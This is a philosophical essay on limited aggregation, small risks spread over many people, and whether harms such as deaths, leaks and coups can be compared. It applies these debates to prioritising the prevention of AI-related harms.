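This is less damaging than the cycle in Norcross's trolley case, where each harm is worse than one of the others. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) points out that Temkin uses relevance to judge which outcomes are worse, whereas Voorhoeve uses it to judge whom we should help. The relation "should be chosen over" need not be transitive, even for a utilitarian. Suppose you have one prize to give, and spectators would be happiest if Ann won, less happy if Bob did, and least happy if Cat did. But losing to Ann in particular would make Cat so miserable that it would outweigh the spectators' preference. Then you should choose Ann over Bob, Bob over Cat, and Cat over Ann. Similarly, a funder could rank all outcomes by how bad they are and still use Voorhoeve's rule to decide whom to help.

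Norcross, Parfit and Halstead all object to how the choice changes with the available options. Suppose the regulator knows it could fix the second or the third system but isn't sure about the first. It should save the livelihoods if it could prevent the death, and prevent the lost days if it couldn't. So it has to investigate whether it can prevent a death that it will not prevent either way.

Voorhoeve answers with a case based on one of Kamm's. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker, but you are not obliged to and would rather live alone. Then you learn that an old friend you once promised to put up wants to stay. You may not break the promise just for privacy, but you may break it to help the asylum seeker. If you aren't sure whether your friend has asked, you should find out, even though you know you will not take him in. In the same way, Voorhoeve thinks it would be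 disrespectful to let someone die to save other people a day each, but not to let them die to save livelihoods. The case does show that an option you reject can affect what you ought to do, but the dying patient might still doubt that this treats them with respect.

Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, accepts that Voorhoeve's rule is consistent, because adding an option can change what matters morally about the others, but argues that it gives the wrong answer for some sets of options. In the regulator's case, suppose the third option is instead a repair that would save 19 livelihoods and prevent 1,000 lost days. This repair beats either of the other options when compared with it alone. But when preventing the death is also an option, Voorhoeve's rule ignores the lost days and picks the 20 livelihoods, by 300 to 285. Mann thinks that once we have decided not to prevent the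 death, for reasons unrelated to lost days, we should count the lost days when choosing between the other two options. She doubts that respect for the dying person forbids this, since the lost days are never counted against that person's claim.

Another of Mann's cases adds a third option to the choice between saving one person's life and curing a million headaches. You can do neither, in which case the million die as well. If we measure each person's claim from the worst that could happen to them, each of the million has a claim about as strong as the dying person's. All the claims are then relevant, so the rule tells you to cure the headaches. Yet the added option doesn't change the choice between the life and the headaches.

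Mann concludes that a claim supports an option only against a particular alternative. If one option beats every other in pairwise comparisons, we should choose it. If the comparisons form a cycle, we should compare each option with the one that beats it and choose the option with the most support in that comparison. In the regulator's original choice, preventing the death has support of 100 against saving the livelihoods, saving the livelihoods has 300 against preventing the lost days, and preventing the lost days has none against preventing the death. By this rule, the regulator should again save the livelihoods. Campbell Brown has proposed a rule that would permit any of the three, but Mann objects that preventing the lost days still seems as wrong as it did when preventing the death was the only alternative.

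A fixed list could give the popular answers about paraplegia and headaches, but doing so would create other problems. If death were infinitely bad, headaches could never outweigh it, but neither could any number of paraplegias, and two deaths would be no worse than one. Alternatively, the total badness of each kind of harm might approach a ceiling as the number of victims grows. Steuwer objects that we would then have almost no reason to save one more person from a severe disability once the numbers were large enough. This is also a problem for comparing catastrophes, because a ceiling on the total badness of deaths would make the last million deaths hardly matter.

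Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, propose a threshold approach instead of comparing claims with one another. Mann notes that sorting claims into fixed classes might avoid cycles, but no number of claims just below a boundary could then outweigh one just above it, even if the claims were nearly indistinguishable. Norcross found this same break in the scale hard to believe.

### Tomlin's mixed groups

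In the regulator's first menu, everyone in a group had the same amount at stake. In real groups, people often have different amounts at stake, and Tomlin shows that the fourth clause is then ambiguous. It could mean comparing a claim with the strongest claim on the other side, which he calls Anchor by Competition, or with the strongest claim on either side, which he calls Anchor by Strength. He argues that both lead to unacceptable results.

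Under Anchor by Competition, adding the same claims to both groups can change which group you should help. For example, group A might be one dying person, with a claim of 100, and group B seven people about to lose their livelihoods, with claims totalling 105. You should narrowly favour B. If three people who will each lose a day then join each group, the new claims in A count because they compete with livelihoods, and A's total rises to 106. The new claims in B don't count because they compete with a death, so B stays at 105 and you should now help A. You should still help A even if a billion lost days were added to B.

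Anchor by Strength treats all lost days alike, but it can make a group less worth saving when a dying person is added to it. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew with an ethics adviser on the radio. With the regulator's numbers, the crew is heading for 1,000 people who will each lose a day, instead of 20 who will lose their livelihoods. Then the crew learns that someone in the larger group is dying. The crew speeds up, but the adviser tells them to turn around. The death has made the lost days irrelevant, so the larger group's total has fallen from 2,000 to 100, which is less than the 300 for the livelihoods.

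Tomlin tries two more complicated rules and finds that they can also make a group lose because someone joins it. He fears that no rule will work. If claims can have different anchors, equal claims may get unequal weight, and if all claims have the same anchor, an extra claim may count against its own side.

In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2020) defends Anchor by Competition and argues that its internal logic is sound. Her later account of reasons suggests why equal claims might count unequally. A lost day is a reason to help A instead of people losing their livelihoods, but it is no reason to help B instead of someone who is dying. That explains the asymmetry, but it doesn't make it much easier to accept that three lost days can make the difference when a billion on the other side cannot. In a thesis abstract, Mann (2026) again defends the view against prominent objections.

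*Relevance Rides Again?* (2020), by Aart van Gils and Tomlin, takes another approach. It matches claims against each other in turn, and a claim needs to be relevant only to the one it is matched with, rather than being counted or excluded at the start. Van Gils calls this sequential claims-matching. In the first case, the seven livelihoods outweigh the death by 5, the lost days on each side cancel out, and B still wins. In the lifeboat case, the livelihoods outweigh the death, but the lost days then outweigh what is left of the livelihoods, so the boat keeps going.

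### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) poses a problem for matching. Hart restates it with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, but the regulator's numbers also work. You can save one person from death or 1,000 people from losing a day, so you save the life. Then 100 people who would otherwise lose their livelihoods join the dying person's side, and seven more join the other. If you match the strongest claims first, the seven livelihoods outweigh the death. The 1,000 lost days, worth 2,000, then outweigh the 100 livelihoods, worth 1,500. You switch sides, even though the side you first chose gained far more. Hart calls this devastating for any view that implies it.

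Steuwer avoids it by letting people with strong claims veto the counting of any claim that is irrelevant to theirs, if counting it would mean they are not saved. The dying person can therefore veto the lost days, which leaves 1,600 against 105. But lost days may still count in the dying person's favour, so the lifeboat doesn't turn around.

Steuwer admits that adding the same harm to both sides can still reverse which side wins. In one example, one side has one dying person and three lost days, and the other has seven lost livelihoods. The lost days count because they support the dying person, who has the strongest claim, and that side wins by 106 to 105. If another dying person is then added to each side, the one on the livelihoods' side can veto the lost days, and that side wins by 205 to 200. Steuwer thinks the change is justified because there is now someone who would die for the sake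 of lost days. That seems a better explanation than any available for the billion lost days, but Hart argues that a version of Horton's first problem still defeats Steuwer's view.

The other half of Horton's dilemma concerns splitting a choice into parts. Suppose side A has one death and 100 livelihoods at stake, and side B has seven livelihoods and 1,000 lost days. There are two ways to divide this into smaller choices:

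| Division | At stake on side A | At stake on side B | Side to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way | 1 death | 7 livelihoods | B |
| | 100 livelihoods | 1,000 lost days | B |
| The other way | 1 death | 1,000 lost days | A |
| | 100 livelihoods | 7 livelihoods | A |

The principle that winning both parts means winning the whole would require you to help B and also to help A. Steuwer and Hart both conclude that every version of limited aggregation must reject it. Horton presented the two problems as alternatives, but Hart sees no reason to accept the other problem as well, since no version of limited aggregation can avoid this one.

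Hart also thinks the principle is less secure than it looks. A football team can be better than another player for player and still lose, because the other side plays well together. Similarly, a death changes whether a lost day counts, so we shouldn't expect the parts to add up. Mann says a reply like hers to Tomlin would also work against Horton.

These replies may save the view from contradiction, but they leave a practical difficulty. Suppose one agency chooses between the death and the seven livelihoods, and another between the 100 livelihoods and the 1,000 lost days. Both agencies would help side B. If they merged and chose between the combined packages, they should help side A, at least if they want to avoid Horton's first problem. Someone who controls how the harms are divided into programmes could then influence who gets help without changing the harms. The division can also affect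 who gets help under full aggregation, but there a side that wins every part also wins the whole, because its total is larger.

### Minor harms in public budgets

Daniel Hausman objected that public health systems routinely treat minor ailments with money that might save people who are dying. Voorhoeve answers that a minor ailment can turn into a serious one, as when an untreated cold leads to a dangerous lung infection, and that in a large population this will happen to somebody. He adds that people may be willing to pay more for a health system that treats their minor ailments, in which case treating them doesn't reduce the money available to save lives.

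He thinks Oregon's 1990 plan for Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, was different. Most of the people who paid for it did not use it, so covering minor ailments was unlikely to bring in more money. Officials caused a public outcry when they ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. Hausman attributes the outcry to compassion, not to any belief about relevance. Voorhoeve replies that his view rests on compassion too, since it requires us to take up each person's position in turn. The outcry fits his view, but also the simpler belief that lives always come first.

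Tomlin doubts that the view applies to many health budgets. The view covers choices in which we must help all of one group or all of another, but a health service can usually treat some people from each. Mann argues that the view's principles can be extended to such cases. Funders who divide money among efforts to reduce different AI harms would need such an extension.

Voorhoeve's point about colds also applies to the fraud that takes $1,000 from each of 200 million people. Most of the victims probably could not justify protecting their $1,000 instead of saving a stranger from permanent paralysis, so their claims would be irrelevant to the stranger's. But if one victim in a thousand would lose their home, 200,000 people would have much stronger claims. A regulator who used limited aggregation would need to know how many such people there were, which cannot be worked out from the $200 billion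 total.

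## Small chances of death spread over many people

A safeguard against an AI catastrophe might lower everyone's chance of dying by a tiny amount, which could add up to many lives saved. Philosophers who reject or limit adding up harms across people have to say how strong a claim each person has to such a small reduction in risk.

### Two ways to measure a claim under risk

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes a million people at risk of a fatal disease. Exactly one will die without treatment, but nobody can find out who. A pill would save that person if everyone took it, but it causes nausea, which is worse for each person than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

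Ex ante assessment is based on each identifiable person's prospects before the outcome is known. The strength of a person's claim is the difference an option makes to their expected well-being. All million people have a small claim against taking the pill, and nobody has a claim in favor of it. Ex post assessment is based on the harms people would suffer in each possible outcome, whoever they turn out to be. Someone will certainly die without the pill, so there is one claim against death and a million claims against nausea. If nausea is too mild to be relevant to death, giving everyone the pill is right on the ex post view and wrong on the ex ante view.

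Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (Heikkinen 2022) simplifies his main argument. A million children will die unless they all get one of two vaccines. Vaccine A fails in a random 1 percent of them, so 10,000 die. Vaccine B always works against the disease, but it kills 10,000 children whom doctors can already identify by a gene. Ex post, the two vaccines are equally bad. Ex ante, A leaves every child with a 1 percent risk of death, while B is certain to kill particular children. Heikkinen agrees with Frick that A is the right choice and that only the ex ante view explains why.

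The same reasoning causes trouble in a case from Francis (2024), *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. A lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, while a Californian called Ted will certainly die of something else. You can save either Ted or the 800. No New Yorker faces more than a one-in-ten-thousand risk, so on the standard ex ante view you should save Ted. Frick avoids this by adding a second kind of moral reason, based on how much well-being an action produces, which can outweigh the claims of individuals. Francis replies that these reasons would have to let 800 deaths outweigh one without letting headaches outweigh a death. An account that managed this would already be a theory of limited aggregation under risk, and would have little need for individual ex ante claims.

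*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) concludes that contractualists should judge risks ex post rather than ex ante. But that view may forbid too much. Suppose a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease and gives each a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Every child's prospects improve, yet it is practically certain that some child will die. Other proposals fall in between. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen) counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they bear. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) would discount claims by objective chances rather than by how uncertain we are.

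### Ten patients or a safer country

In *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025), a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for only one of two things. The first is a treatment for ten patients who will certainly die without it and almost certainly survive with it. The second is research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's money would reduce the risk to five in ten million. The expected number of lives saved is

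100,000,000 × (0.000001 − 0.0000005) = 50.

Arthur would therefore save 40 more lives in expectation by funding the research. Curran uses the case as a model of longtermist projects, which usually change any one future person's prospects only slightly. She argues that Arthur should treat the patients under all four theories she considers, whether he compares claims pairwise or uses limited aggregation, and whether he judges the risk ex ante or ex post.

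Ex ante, each patient stands to gain almost a whole life, while each citizen stands to gain a one-in-two-million reduction in their chance of dying. Pairwise comparison clearly favors the patients. Limited aggregation does too, unless the citizens' claims are relevant. To decide whether they are, Curran adapts Voorhoeve's test and asks whether you could permissibly refuse to save someone from the larger harm if saving them meant suffering the smaller one yourself.

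In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He can't see any cars, but there is a tiny risk that one will appear and kill him if he crosses. Curran expects most people to agree that he must cross anyway. If so, a tiny risk of death fails the test, and the citizens' claims are no more relevant than headaches would be when weighed against the patients' deaths.

In Curran's analysis, the potential victims' claims to AI research are as weak ex post as they were ex ante, because an AI catastrophe would kill all 100 million people in the country or none of them. Arthur's money has only a one-in-two-million chance of making any difference to them, so Curran discounts each person's claim by 99.99995 percent. The ex post view would be more favorable to the research if each citizen's risk were independent of everyone else's. About 100 people would then die without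 the research and about 50 with it, and Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save fifty other people.

Curran argues that limited aggregation doesn't help, because the discounted claims fail the same test. Arthur is also nearly certain that nobody else will die if he treats the patients, so he can't justify letting the patients die by pointing to people he expects to save. Curran accepts that the two versions of the case have the same expected value, but thinks expected value matters only as a guide to what we can reasonably expect to happen.

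A comment on Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* shows how much independence matters. AMF, the Against Malaria Foundation, distributes bed nets. The commenter calculates that if each net has an independent 0.3 percent chance of preventing a death, 330 million nets are more than 99 percent certain to save at least 988,000 people, though nobody can say which people. Ex post, almost a million people have strong claims to the nets, but ex ante each person's claim is only 0.3 percent as strong as a claim to be saved from certain death.

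### When the reduction is larger

Curran argues that people have weaker claims when an action would reduce their risk only slightly, even if the initial risk is much larger than one in a million, as many of the risks longtermists care about may be. She thinks reductions will usually be small because we have so little control over the very far future. She makes exceptions for projects with fairly predictable effects, such as leaving money in trust, and allows that future people might have stronger claims if they were going to be very badly off.

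This reply is compatible with supporting policies that greatly reduce the risk to people alive now. Suppose a policy cuts each living person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a thousand. Each person's claim is then 2,000 times as strong as in Arthur's case, and in a country of 100 million the policy saves an expected 100,000 lives. The initial risk does matter as a limit on how much the risk can be reduced, so in this example it must be at least one in a thousand.

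Such a claim is a borderline case under Curran's test, and people who agree about Harry could disagree about it. Francis cites an estimate of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States. The risk reduction that Arthur could buy is therefore equal to the risk of five car trips, and nobody could justify letting a child choke to avoid that. A one-in-a-thousand risk equals the risk of 10,000 trips, or almost fourteen years of driving somewhere and back every day. If you had to take that risk all at once to save a drowning stranger, many people would probably say that you could refuse, and would call you brave if you went in. But someone with forty years to live would lose only about two weeks of life in expectation, which seems a modest sacrifice to save a life. Even if the claim passed, it might not be relevant, because Curran offers the test only as a necessary condition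 for relevance.

Arthur's options, with the one-in-a-thousand policy added, come out like this:

| View | Independent risks, cut by 5 in 10 million | Shared risk, cut by 5 in 10 million | Shared risk, cut by 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | AI research | AI research | AI policy |
| Ex ante pairwise comparison | Patients | Patients | Patients |
| Ex ante limited aggregation | Patients | Patients | AI policy, if the claims are relevant |
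| Ex post pairwise comparison | AI research, if numbers break ties | Patients | Patients |
| Ex post limited aggregation | AI research | Patients | AI policy, if the claims are relevant |

A larger reduction in risk makes no difference under strict pairwise comparison, because a one-in-a-thousand reduction still gives a person a far weaker claim than someone facing near-certain death. But this standard is demanding, since applied ex ante it also puts treating one dying patient ahead of providing any number of bed nets. If limited aggregation is correct, the result depends on where the threshold lies and how much a policy can achieve.

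The answer to the second question is very uncertain. The Delphi experts expected the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics to fall by ten percentage points. That would cut each person's risk of death by one in 80,000 if the catastrophe killed a million people at random out of the world's eight billion, and by one in ten if it killed everyone. The experts' top level of severity covers both outcomes, so we can't tell from their figures whether people's claims would be strong enough.

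The rerun also covers only people who already exist. Risk-weighted expected welfare is a measure that lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. Mogensen (2024) points out in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that this measure makes no sense for people who exist in only some outcomes of a gamble. Ex ante views face a similar difficulty if they base people's claims on what each person can expect.

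### One donation or the whole policy

A single donor usually can't buy a one-in-a-thousand reduction, but suppose 2,000 donors each give as much as Arthur and their effects add up. Together they could reduce everyone's risk by one in a thousand or treat 20,000 patients. Pooling the money makes each citizen's claim 2,000 times stronger but leaves each patient's claim unchanged. If a one-in-a-thousand claim is relevant and a one-in-two-million claim is not, each donor acting alone should treat ten patients, but the donors acting together should fund the policy. The policy saves 100,000 people in expectation, compared with 20,000 for treatment.

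In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis warns that we can divide a worthwhile reduction in risk into parts that each look too small to bother with. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who did that every day for eighty years would have about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. It would be foolish to decide about each crossing separately and never consider the habit.

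Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, argue that people are obliged to contribute in at least some cases like voting, fighting in a just war and reducing carbon emissions, even though one person's contribution may give each other person only a tiny expected benefit. Heikkinen answers that limited aggregation can give you a reason to vote without allowing you to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. People who accept full aggregation also have difficulty explaining why you should contribute when your own effect is negligible. This is a fair defense of limited aggregation, but it doesn't settle whether Arthur should think of himself as one of the 2,000.

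Curran's chapter on future people's complaints illustrates this problem with a city of ten million that faces a 0.05 percent chance of a volcanic eruption killing everyone. An engineering project would remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives in expectation, but the same money could instead save one patient, Donald. By the reasoning Curran applied to AI, contractualists should save Donald. She finds this hard to accept because governments seem obliged to prepare for natural disasters.

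She suggests justifying the whole program of disaster prevention instead of each project. A single project is like one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, and will probably save nobody. The program is like holding a ticket in each of 3,000 such lotteries, which gives a 95 percent chance of winning at least once, so there will almost certainly turn out to be people whom the program saved. Curran sees two problems with this. First, a program with a 70 percent chance of saving lives also seems worth having, but a claim discounted by 30 percent still loses in pairwise comparison to the claim of someone who would certainly die. Second, a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a good program.

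Curran doubts that programs can justify work on catastrophic risk, because each project does so little. At Arthur's odds, it would take about six million independent projects to have a 95 percent chance that at least one would save lives. If the projects all aim to prevent the same catastrophe, their combined chance of saving anyone can't exceed the chance that the catastrophe would happen without them. So a program against a one-in-a-million catastrophe is very unlikely to save lives, but one against a catastrophe with a 20 percent chance of happening might have a substantial chance.

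A government deciding whether to adopt a policy should assess the whole policy, since that is what it is choosing. A donor whose money won't affect what anyone else does has a better case for looking only at the donation. A donor who contributes to a coordinated effort is in between and should at least ask what the money adds to it. Asking this would identify the useless project, but the answer may again be the tiny reduction in risk that Curran considers too weak.

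### Discounting before or after judging relevance

Curran discounts the citizens' claims first and then asks whether they are relevant. She credits Kacper Kowalczyk with the objection that an ex post theory could check relevance first and discount afterwards. One person's death is obviously relevant to another's, so all 100 million claims would count. Discounting them would then leave the equivalent of 50 deaths against the patients' ten, so Arthur should fund the research.

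Curran replies with the example of a new flight path over a remote island. It would save a great many passengers time but expose the island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. Imposing that risk seems acceptable. But if we judge relevance before discounting, the passengers' claims are irrelevant to a death, so we can never impose even the smallest risk of death for the sake of convenience.

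To avoid this problem, Francis proposes measuring the strength of a claim in two ways. Voorhoeve's rule uses strength to decide whether a claim stays relevant, whether it makes other claims irrelevant, and how much it adds to the total. Francis would base the first decision on the worst harm the person might suffer, however unlikely, and the other two on the expected harm. The islander's claim then stays relevant but is too weak to exclude the passengers' claims. The citizens' claims stay relevant to the patients' deaths and together outweigh those deaths by 50 to 10.

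Francis defends this by returning to the New Yorkers:

1. You should save the 800 random New Yorkers instead of Ted.
2. You should do so because their claims are relevant, although each faces only a one-in-ten-thousand risk.
3. Whether someone's claim is relevant can't depend on how many other people would benefit along with them.
4. So the claims are still relevant if there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all eight million will die and otherwise none will.

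If this is right, correlation between the risks doesn't affect relevance. Someone with Curran's ex post view could accept the first step and reject the second, because 800 people will certainly die in the lottery. Francis asks who has those 800 strong claims, since no New Yorker faces more than a tiny risk. To assign a strong claim to an unnamed victim, we would have to let the number of other people at risk affect the claim, which is the kind of adding that critics of aggregation wanted to avoid.

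Francis's view doesn't fit the test with Harry, whose tiny risk of death doesn't excuse him from saving the child, so its supporters need another account of when a claim is relevant. Francis suggests that a claim is irrelevant only if appealing to it would disrespect the person with the stronger claim, and doesn't think that protecting millions of people from a small risk of death is disrespectful.

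If one random Californian will die unless you let everyone in Texas have a migraine, Francis's view implies that you should prevent the migraines, provided enough people live in Texas. Each Californian's risk of death is too small to exclude the migraines from consideration. To make this easier to accept, Francis estimates that pollution from manufacturing in-flight entertainment systems might cause 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet few people think it obvious that we must stop making them. The estimate assumes that pollution is proportional to spending, but the example works even if the pollution causes only one death.

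### Horton's row of buttons

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that risk shows that no version of limited aggregation is adequate. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, made a similar argument earlier. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, sets out Horton's version in three cases, which work here with a million people on each side:

1. You can cure one person's headache, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that this will kill someone else. You should cure it, much as you may drive to the pharmacy for aspirin.
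2. You can cure a million headaches, but one random person out of a million others will certainly die. You should not.
3. You walk along a corridor with a million buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives another person one of a million lottery tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and whoever holds it dies.

Each button seems to offer the same choice as the first case, so you should press it. But pressing them all has the same result as the second case.

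Wu answers that the trouble doesn't come from risk. Suppose you should save 40 arms instead of two lives, 1,600 fingers instead of 80 arms, and one life instead of 3,200 fingers. If you make these choices on three successive days, you save 40 arms, 1,600 fingers and one life. The opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. Anyone who accepts limited aggregation must therefore already deny that a series of right choices is always right as a whole.

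Wu thinks we should deny it anyway. You needn't give up a tiny fraction of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar, but you may have to give up a whole dollar so that a vast number of strangers gain one each. Wu's reply protects limited aggregation from inconsistency, but it also means a regulator can't approve a long series of small AI risks one at a time and assume the whole series is acceptable. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar asks whether we may still run such risks repeatedly when we know some of them will eventually kill people.

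### What would have to be given up

Heikkinen applies the dispute to Sarah, a donor with a million dollars. She can give it to GiveDirectly, which would make a definite difference to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for a very small chance of greatly helping a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible views that reject or limit aggregation favor GiveDirectly, at least if the research's expected value isn't overwhelmingly larger, though longtermists usually think it is. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should argue for full aggregation, since a compromise would support few of their projects.

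Curran doesn't insist that her argument counts against longtermism. It might instead count against the theories that reject or limit adding, since they seem to rule out so much sensible preparation for disasters. A plausible theory should forbid letting a man on a railway track die to spare any number of train passengers a delay, and it should at least permit us to work on catastrophic risks, but Curran also suspects that no theory can consistently do both. Francis's view does both, because the man's near-certain death excludes the passengers' delays while small risks of death still count against certain deaths. But anyone who accepts it must also let the random Californian die to spare enough Texans a migraine.

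## Are some harms impossible to compare?

In the examples about adding and risk, every harm had a number, such as 100 for a death and 2 for a lost day. Nobody knows what number to give a leaked medical record or the end of free elections, and some philosophers think that harms so different in kind may have no order. If they have none, a complete ranking of AI harms is impossible, even with perfect forecasts and an agreed way of adding up harms to different people.

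### Four ideas that people run together

Two harms are incommensurable if no single unit measures both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who found that a square's side and diagonal can't both be whole-number multiples of the same unit. Yet the diagonal is clearly longer, and similarly, you can judge that a death is worse than a leaked medical record without a unit that measures both.

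Two harms are incomparable if neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Writers often use "incomparable" and "incommensurable" interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for pairs with no such order. But "incommensurable" can also mean that no shared scale measures both things, and harms like that can still be ranked. A judge can think a wrongful conviction worse than a month's delay without any scale that measures both justice and time. The two ideas are easy to confuse. In a post on AI's "incommensurability problem", McCay starts from values that no single metric can compare, such as justice and efficiency in legal work, and soon asks how to align an AI system that has to choose between outcomes it can't compare on a shared scale.

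Some people think that even the smallest amount of one value matters more than any amount of another. On a weaker version, this is true only above some threshold. Someone who thinks one death is worse than any number of leaked records has ranked the two harms, so they are not treating them as incomparable. Chang doubts that even human life always comes first. An emergency-room doctor could efficiently save lives for 20 hours a day instead of 16. If she spends some of the extra hours on good meals, Chang doesn't think she has misjudged what life and food are worth.

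People may also refuse to trade one thing for another. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagines someone offering you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks you can't have real companionship unless you regard it as incomparable with money. He doesn't say companionship is worth more, because then anyone who chose the money would be acting against reason. Chang disagrees in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, arguing that if friendship and money were incomparable, we should be as reluctant to trade in either direction. But people who would never sell a friend might gladly give up money to have one. Chang thinks they are comparing the two, and emphatically rank friendship above money, at least up to some sum.

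Suppose an AI system leaks the therapy notes of many patients, and another system's mistake kills one.

| Idea | What it means here | Are the harms unranked? |
|---|---|---|
| No common unit | No unit measures both the leak and the death | Not necessarily |
| No comparison | Neither is worse, and they are not equally bad | Yes |
| Overriding | The death is worse than any number of leaks | No |
| Refusal to trade | A hospital will not sell its patients' notes at any price | Not necessarily |

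The hospital in the last row might still cut its spending on data security to keep its emergency ward open. We can infer from its refusal to sell how it thinks it should treat patients, but not how it ranks leaks against deaths.

Chang also argues that one thing can be better or worse than another only in some respect. A leak of therapy notes, for example, might damage a patient's trust in doctors more than a broken leg would, but interfere less with their ability to work. Some disputes about which AI harm is worse may therefore end once people say what they are comparing, but this won't settle disputes about which harm is worse overall, because overall badness has many parts.

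A million deaths and an authoritarian takeover are more plausibly incomparable than a leak and a death. Yet people often talk as if even these could be ranked. The Delphi team, for example, suspected that it had matched authoritarian lock-in with too few deaths, which assumes that some larger number would be roughly as bad.

### Harms and wrongs

Suppose an automated hiring system rejects a woman because she is a woman, and a week later she finds a better job. She may be no worse off overall, but many people would say the company wronged her. Discrimination belongs on the same scale as other losses of welfare if it is bad only because it makes people worse off. But if it is also bad because it wrongs them, a count of lost jobs, income and health will leave out part of what is bad about it.

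The second view seems right, and it supports the claim that no single unit measures all harms. Kant distinguished values that have a price from values that have dignity, and later philosophers have said that rights and human lives have a special status, so they do not belong on the same scale as pleasure or economic efficiency. But harms that differ in status can still be compared. Nearly everyone would agree that one discriminatory rejection is less bad than a million deaths, though nobody could say by how many units.

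Elizabeth Anderson argues for something closer to incomparability. Suppose you can save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks that in ordinary moral thinking you ask what you owe to your mother and to your friend, and don't compare how valuable they are overall. If such a comparison would serve no practical purpose, she thinks it is neither true nor false. Chang replies that people sometimes need to make comparisons Anderson considers pointless. Setting a budget is plausibly one of those times. A government that pays for both discrimination cases and pandemic defences has to decide how much each will get, and it can hardly do so just by listing what it owes to whom.

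The wrongness of an act can also limit what someone may do. A government might believe that its own agencies must never discriminate, even when discriminating would prevent more discrimination by others. This belief concerns the government's conduct, so it doesn't determine how bad discrimination is compared with other harms. Defenders of such duties can still say which consideration takes priority. In Chang's account, extreme defenders never let the duties give way, while moderate ones do when enough is at stake, as when breaking a duty would prevent a global nuclear holocaust.

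Victims of wrongs often feel that nothing could make up for what happened to them, and they may be right, but that isn't evidence that the harms are incomparable. James Griffin points out that what you lose by choosing one thing can be irreplaceable even when the choice is easy. Someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate may choose two scoops of vanilla and still miss the chocolate. Chang similarly reads Rawls's point about the separateness of persons as the claim that one person's benefit does not compensate for another's hardship, a claim that leaves open which of the two is larger.

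### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability began as an argument about preferences. Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. Raz applied it to value, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem exactly equal either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. So the two careers seem incomparable. Chang later named this the small-improvement argument.

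It works for harms too. Suppose criminals could use AI to engineer a pandemic that would kill a million people, or a general could use AI to seize a country of 50 million and rule it as a dictator for thirty years.

1. The pandemic is not worse than the coup, and the coup is not worse than the pandemic.
2. A slightly milder pandemic, in which one of the million survives and nothing else changes, is less bad than the original.
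3. The milder pandemic is still not less bad than the coup.
4. If the original pandemic and the coup were equally bad, the milder pandemic would be less bad than the coup.
5. So the original pandemic and the coup are not equally bad.

Even Taurek should accept the second premise, since the milder pandemic is better for one person and worse for nobody. The fourth follows from the ordinary logic of "worse than", because anything less bad than one of two equal harms must be less bad than the other. So the argument depends on the first and third premises, which rest on the feeling that neither harm is worse than the other and that a difference of one life would not change this.

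The simplest reading of the result is that the pandemic and the coup are incomparable. On this reading, neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad, so they cannot be ranked.

Chang thinks this reading overlooks a fourth possibility, which she calls parity. Two things are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, explain that when two things are on a par, a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other, but a large improvement would. Parfit similarly thought that poets and novelists could be imprecisely equal, and that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

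If parity exists, no list of scores can represent it. The original pandemic would be on a par with the coup, and the coup with the milder pandemic, but the original pandemic is worse than the milder one. If being on a par meant having the same score, all three would share a score, which would wrongly rank the two pandemics as equally bad. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a machine would have to learn about parity from pairs of items rather than from single items.

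John Broome attributes the puzzle to vagueness. A word is vague if it has borderline cases, as "bald" does even when we know exactly how many hairs someone has. "Worse than" may be vague too. Broome imagines a line of churches, ranging from very impressive to not impressive at all, and compares each with Stonehenge. Some are more impressive than Stonehenge, some are less impressive, and for those in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. In the same way, it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that the pandemic is worse than the coup. On this reading, the pandemic is either worse than the coup, less bad, or equally bad, but it is indeterminate which.

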